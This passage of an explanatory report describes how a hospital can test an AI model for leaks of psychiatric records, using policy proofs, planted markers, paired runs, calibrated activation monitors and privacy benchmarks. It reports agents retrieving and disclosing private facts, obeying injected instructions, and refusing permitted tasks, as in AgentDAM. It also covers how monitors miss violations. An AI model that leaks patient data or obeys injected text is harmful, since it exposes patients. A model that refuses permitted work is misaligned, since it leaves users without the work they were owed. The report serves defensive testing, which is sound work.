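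In one example, a to-do list application lets any user create lists and view their own, but a separate rule forbids interns to create lists. If a programmer merges the two rules into one, the solver finds an intern who could view lists under the old policy but not under the new one, because the merged rule blocks interns from both actions.

The hospital can use the same technique to test a requirement. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can themselves take the form of Cedar policies. The hospital could write a limit that permits everything except the reading of psychiatric notes by anyone other than the named clinicians, and have the solver check that the real policy stays within it:

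requests the policy permits ⊆ requests the limit permits

If a forgotten billing rule lets clerks open any record with an unpaid invoice, the solver will return a counterexample in which a clerk can open a psychiatric note.

Such a proof covers only the decision Cedar makes from the facts it receives. If the list of a nurse's patients is out of date, or a tool never sends Cedar a request, the nurse still gets the record even though the proof holds. The Copilot email fault was in the code that applied Microsoft's rules, so a proof about the rules would still have succeeded.

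The hospital therefore needs to rerun the table on the live system after every change to the policy or the software, including updates to the record system, the search index, the assistant's tools and the model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging what to share. For example, a model trained to be more helpful may bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

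### Marker records

To test whether restricted data reaches the assistant, the hospital can plant a record that exists nowhere else. It could invent a patient whose psychiatric notes mention treatment at "Corvane House", give the assistant ordinary tasks about that patient, and search for "Corvane House" in tool results, the model's context, saved memories and outgoing messages. Office365ITPros tested Microsoft's fix this way with its invented "Project Bunny".

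Putting a different marker in each copy of a record shows which copy the assistant read. If the notes say "Corvane House" and an old spreadsheet export says "Tellam House", a letter that mentions Tellam House shows that the assistant read the spreadsheet. The hospital should also plant a marker in a record that the assistant is allowed to read. If the search misses that marker, the search is broken and its clean results can't be trusted.

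Finding a marker is close to conclusive, but its absence is much weaker evidence, because the assistant may have read the record and written "a private clinic", or the record may have influenced a letter that doesn't mention treatment.

*PrivacyPeek* uses a similar method on a larger scale. Each of its 1,182 cases lists invented facts that the task doesn't need, and a program searches the results of the agent's tool calls for exact matches. Every task can be completed without retrieving these facts, but the ten agents tested retrieved at least one in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. The researchers then switched off the tools and asked a follow-up question designed to draw out a protected fact, which worked in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases. A language model judged those answers because exact matching can't recognise a paraphrase.

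### Paired runs

The hospital tests noninterference experimentally by checking whether a restricted record influences the results of a task. It runs the task, changes only that record, runs the task again and compares the results.

If the assistant isn't supposed to read the notes at all, its context should be identical in both runs, apart from things like the time of day. A program can check this by comparing the two contexts character by character. Any other difference means that something from the notes got through, even if the assistant's final letters are the same.

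If the assistant may read the notes but must not let them affect a letter to an employer, the hospital has to test this by comparing outputs, which vary by chance. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 revealed different private facts across repeated runs of the same prompt. A single pair of outputs could therefore differ even if the notes had no influence, or match by luck even if they did.

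Suppose the assistant offers the employer Thursday in 28 of 50 runs when the notes record depression, and in 22 of 50 when they record no illness. The difference is 12 percentage points. Its approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50 + 0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.19

The true difference could be from −7 to +31 points, so the hospital can't tell whether the notes matter. If 500 runs of each version gave the same proportions, the margin of error would shrink to about ±6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

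The hospital also has to decide what to compare, because the assistant can write the same letter in both versions of a test but call different tools or send only one of the letters. A test that compares a record of depression with a record of no illness doesn't establish what would happen with a record of addiction or self-harm.

### What zero failures can establish

Suppose the hospital runs 300 independent trials and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

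(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Tighter bounds soon become expensive:

| Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Independent trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single leak in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the leak rate to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate could mean 100 leaks in a month when a hospital's assistant handles 10,000 tasks.

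The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mixture of tasks as real use. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks aren't 300 independent trials, because a task that leaks once will probably leak again. The bound also doesn't cover situations that the hospital left out of its sample. If none of the 300 trials included a referral letter with hidden instructions, the result gives no information about prompt injection, and attackers will look for untested cases like this.

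### Setting a monitor's alarm threshold

Monitors also stop permitted work, so they need a further test. Gao audited monitors that read activations and asked when a score becomes a valid reason to interrupt an agent. The audit requires anyone making a claim about a monitor to state eight things: what the monitor predicts, what information is available at that point, which cases count as the same case, when the monitor reads its score, what unit an alarm interrupts, what the monitor is compared with, how the threshold was set, and what losses alarms cause.

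The unit matters because an agent's task contains many checks. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless checks and a task has ten independent ones, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599 = 0.401

If a hospital runs ten independent checks on each task, and each check wrongly flags 5% of permitted tasks, about 40.1% of permitted tasks would set off at least one alarm. With 20 checks, the figure is 64.2%. If the checks aren't independent, the rate for ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the hospital has to measure false alarms per task rather than calculate them from the rate per check.

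One way to set the threshold is to run a number of permitted tasks, record each task's highest score, and use the highest of all as the threshold. The monitor then raises an alarm only above that level. This fails if more than 5% of future permitted tasks would score higher still. For that to happen, every one of the m calibration tasks must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. To keep this risk at or below 5%:

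0.95^m ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

The hospital therefore needs at least 59 independent permitted tasks to certify, with 95% confidence, a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The calculation is the same as for zero failures. With 58 tasks, the risk of certifying a threshold whose false alarm rate is above 5% would be 5.1%, slightly over the 5% allowed. With 100 tasks, the hospital can lower the threshold from the highest score to the second-highest.

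The certificate holds only if future tasks resemble the calibration tasks. It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch anything, since a threshold too high to reach would produce no false alarms.

### Gao's results in four settings

Gao applied these requirements to four collections of test cases. The table compares a monitor that used only text with one that also used activations. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The last two columns show how many positive cases the monitors caught with thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms.

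| Test cases | What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Caught, text | Caught, text and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 2 of 38 | 1 of 38 |
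| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. The gain on Models Under Pressure was 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 15 to 43. Some of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but activations still raised detection from 62.3% to 70.7% on the 762 requests that didn't. Neither monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao required at both the 5% and 10% thresholds.

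The widest gap between ranking and detection came from another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC is computed over single attempts, while each case groups up to ten attempts at the same task. But a monitor can have a high AUROC and catch nothing even when both are measured on the same unit. Suppose 92 of 100 permitted tasks score below every violation, and the other eight score above every violation. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most five permitted tasks must lie above all the violations, so the monitor catches none of them.

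With 38 positive cases, the monitor's true detection rate could be as high as about 7.6% by the zero-failure formula. Even then, the monitor would be nearly useless. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore labels the AgentDojo test as having too little support.

At the 10% threshold, the main AgentDojo activation monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases, but its false alarm rate was 18.7%. A rate that high would have occurred by chance only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test tasks had been alike, so the tasks evidently differed in some way that affected the monitor. Hospitals should expect the same problem when they calibrate a monitor on one ward and use it on another.

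ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent permitted cases for calibration, and even a 10% threshold needs 29. When there are too few cases, Gao's procedure leaves the monitor off and doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success.

Selecting a monitor by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. In an exploratory LASR test, Gao trained a monitor for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% threshold made detection much worse.

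These four case studies show that a hospital needs more than a developer's AUROC to decide whether to let a monitor halt its assistant. We can't estimate from them how often activation monitors fail in general, because there are only four, and both agent tests used the same 7-billion-parameter model and read a single layer.

#### Why activations add no information

A model with fixed parameters computes its activations from its input. If O is the complete input and A the activations, then A = f(O) for some fixed function f. Any alarm rule h that uses activations can therefore be rewritten as a rule that uses only the input:

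h(A) = h(f(O))

Someone who knows the complete input O learns nothing more about the outcome Y from the activations A. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0.

Activations can still be useful, because the model has already computed the function f, while a text monitor would have to learn f or something equivalent. Similarly, a sorted list holds no more information than an unsorted one, but finding its largest number takes less work. Activations can also help when a monitor sees only part of the input, such as the latest message.

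A probe cannot be used to determine whether a sentence about depression came from the psychiatric notes or the discharge record if the text in the context is the same in both cases, because the activations are then identical.

### Benchmarks for agents

Several public benchmarks test whether agents use and share private data appropriately. AgentDAM (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests data minimisation, which means using sensitive information only where the task requires it. PrivacyLens (Shao and colleagues, 2024) and CIMemories test whether a disclosure suits the recipient and the situation, following Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

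| | AgentDAM | PrivacyLens | CIMemories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Act on a website, using a chat or email supplied with the task | Write the final message after a pre-written series of tool calls | Write a message, using stored facts about the user |
| Size | 246 tasks | 493 scenarios | 10 invented people, each with about 147 facts and 46 tasks |
| Violation | An irrelevant sensitive fact appears in an action | The message reveals a listed sensitive fact | A fact appears at least once where it should be withheld |
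| Work done | The website ends up in the right state | Helpfulness from 0 to 3 | Share of necessary facts included |

In AgentDAM, GPT-4o leaked data in 36.2% of tasks. Long free text was the riskiest output. At least one of the models leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a post for a discussion site, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

PrivacyLens gives the model a fixed history, so it can't show what the model would have chosen to open. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) turned 389 PrivacyLens scenarios into live tasks with working email, chat and calendar software. GPT-5.4 leaked in 33.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 58.8%. Across five models, 79.2% of the protected facts entered the agent's context.

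Telling the agents to respect privacy only lowered the average leak rate from 46.8% to 43.0%. Wang and Zhang then added a second model, which listed the facts the agent had read, checked each outgoing message, and could make a detail more general or block it. This cut the rate to 17.8%. The second model's list left out about 30% of the protected facts the agent had read, so it couldn't block those.

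CIMemories measures how leaks build up over repeated use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of private facts in the wrong context after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%. Leaks compound in the same way as Gao's false alarms. A fact that leaks in 5% of runs has a 22.6% chance of leaking at least once in five runs. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training a small Qwen3 model to judge context kept its leak rate below 5% over 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without that training.

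*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office tasks in which they receive sensitive material along with the material they need. The share of tasks with at least one violation ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Models leaked more when writing to their user's superiors than to subordinates. These rates don't predict how often an assistant would leak in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen to elicit oversharing.

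#### Faults in the scoring

A privacy benchmark needs a list of what counts as private, and some lists are wrong. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivacyAlign* that the PrivacyLens benchmark often marks information as sensitive even though the recipient asked for it. In one scenario, a user emails a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the benchmark lists the available dates, the questions for the doctor and the partner's relevant medical history as things to withhold. An agent can get a perfect privacy score in this scenario only by leaving out details the clinic needs.

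A language model generated the labels in CIMemories, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many are missing from the released data. Tamber and colleagues regenerated them with GPT-5.5 and the benchmark's own script. Under the new labels, a job applicant must tell a prospective employer about a past violation in recording medication. People also disagree about such cases. In PrivacyAlign's data, pairs of human annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether a response leaked information.

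Most benchmarks also use a language model to judge whether a leak occurred. Researchers often measure the model's agreement with people by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. According to *PrivAct* (2026), the PrivacyLens judge originally had a kappa of 0.82. When *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) rechecked 120 of the judge's decisions, including many on text that privacy tools had rewritten, kappa was about 0.51. A judge tested on plain disclosures may be much less reliable when a control replaces specific details with general ones.

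Judges do better with an explicit rule. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), where each task states what the agent may share, the judge agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks. Judges can also err mostly in one direction. An appendix to *CI-Work* (2026) reports that 38 of the judge's 43 mistakes were missed disclosures, so the benchmark probably understates leak rates. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) handles judge error better by using two judges, comparing them with human labels on 400 outputs, and correcting its rates for the errors found.

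In one comparison in the AgentDAM paper, the column of privacy scores repeats the task completion rates from the main results. The paper uses this comparison to argue that asking a model whether it would share something makes the model look more careful than it is in action. With the privacy scores from the main results instead, the claim still holds for GPT-4o (0.92 when asked, 0.64 in action), but Llama 3.3 70B scores higher in action (0.88) than when asked (0.82).

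### Violations prevented and work lost

An assistant that refuses every request will pass any leak test. In PrivacyPeek, the model that retrieved the fewest unneeded facts also completed the fewest tasks, just 54%. A low violation rate on its own can therefore mean that a control works or that the assistant has stopped being useful. The hospital needs to run the same tasks with the control off and on, and calculate two numbers:

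violations prevented = 1 − (violations with the control ÷ violations without it)

permitted work lost = 1 − (tasks completed with the control ÷ tasks completed without it)

In AgentDAM, a prompt with privacy instructions and worked examples reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 36.2% of tasks to 8.5%, while completed tasks fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. That is about 77% fewer leaks and 9% fewer completed tasks. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that most of the drop in completed tasks came from needless refusals, such as declining to comment on a post.

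The checker in AgentPrivArena prevented about 62% of leaks, while average helpfulness fell only from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3. Some tasks still failed badly. In one, the checker generalised so many details that the final message no longer answered the question. A hospital should look at the worst cases as well as the average, because a handover note that omits a drug allergy does more harm than one that is slightly vaguer.

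*PrivacyFlow* (2026) combines the two measures, counting a series of tasks as passed only if nothing leaks and average usefulness is at least 0.5. An agent therefore can't pass by staying silent, but the combined score doesn't show whether a failing agent leaked data or did poor work. Lahjouji and Colaco would also measure the burden on users, such as how often a control requests approval.

Some models do well at both completing tasks and avoiding unneeded data. In PrivacyPeek, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of tasks, but GPT-5.1 retrieved unneeded facts in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. A hospital might gain more by switching models than by tightening a control on its current one.

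### Isolated systems and invented patients

A leak test can expose the data it uses. If the hospital tested with real psychiatric notes, they could end up in a stranger's inbox and would certainly end up in the test logs. If it also copied Wang and Zhang's scoring method, which used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it would send the notes to those three companies.

The test system also needs to be isolated from the outside world, because an agent under test can take real actions, as Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own evaluations showed. Wang and Zhang ran their email, chat and other services on a private network with no route out, so no message could reach a real person. They cleared the services and loaded fresh records for every task, which kept one trial from affecting the next.

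Invented records also make the tests more accurate, because the testers know exactly which facts are restricted, can plant markers, and can change one diagnosis while leaving everything else alone. But invented records are usually tidier than real ones, with fewer misfiled letters and half-finished notes. Isolated systems also leave out some situations. Wang and Zhang couldn't convert 104 of the PrivacyLens scenarios, including those with group conversations, and think the leak rates they measured are probably too low as a result.

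Tests on an isolated copy also can't find a wrong permission or an overshared folder in the live system. To find those, the hospital can add a few invented patients to the real record system, block outgoing mail from the test accounts, and run the permission table and the marker searches on the invented patients.
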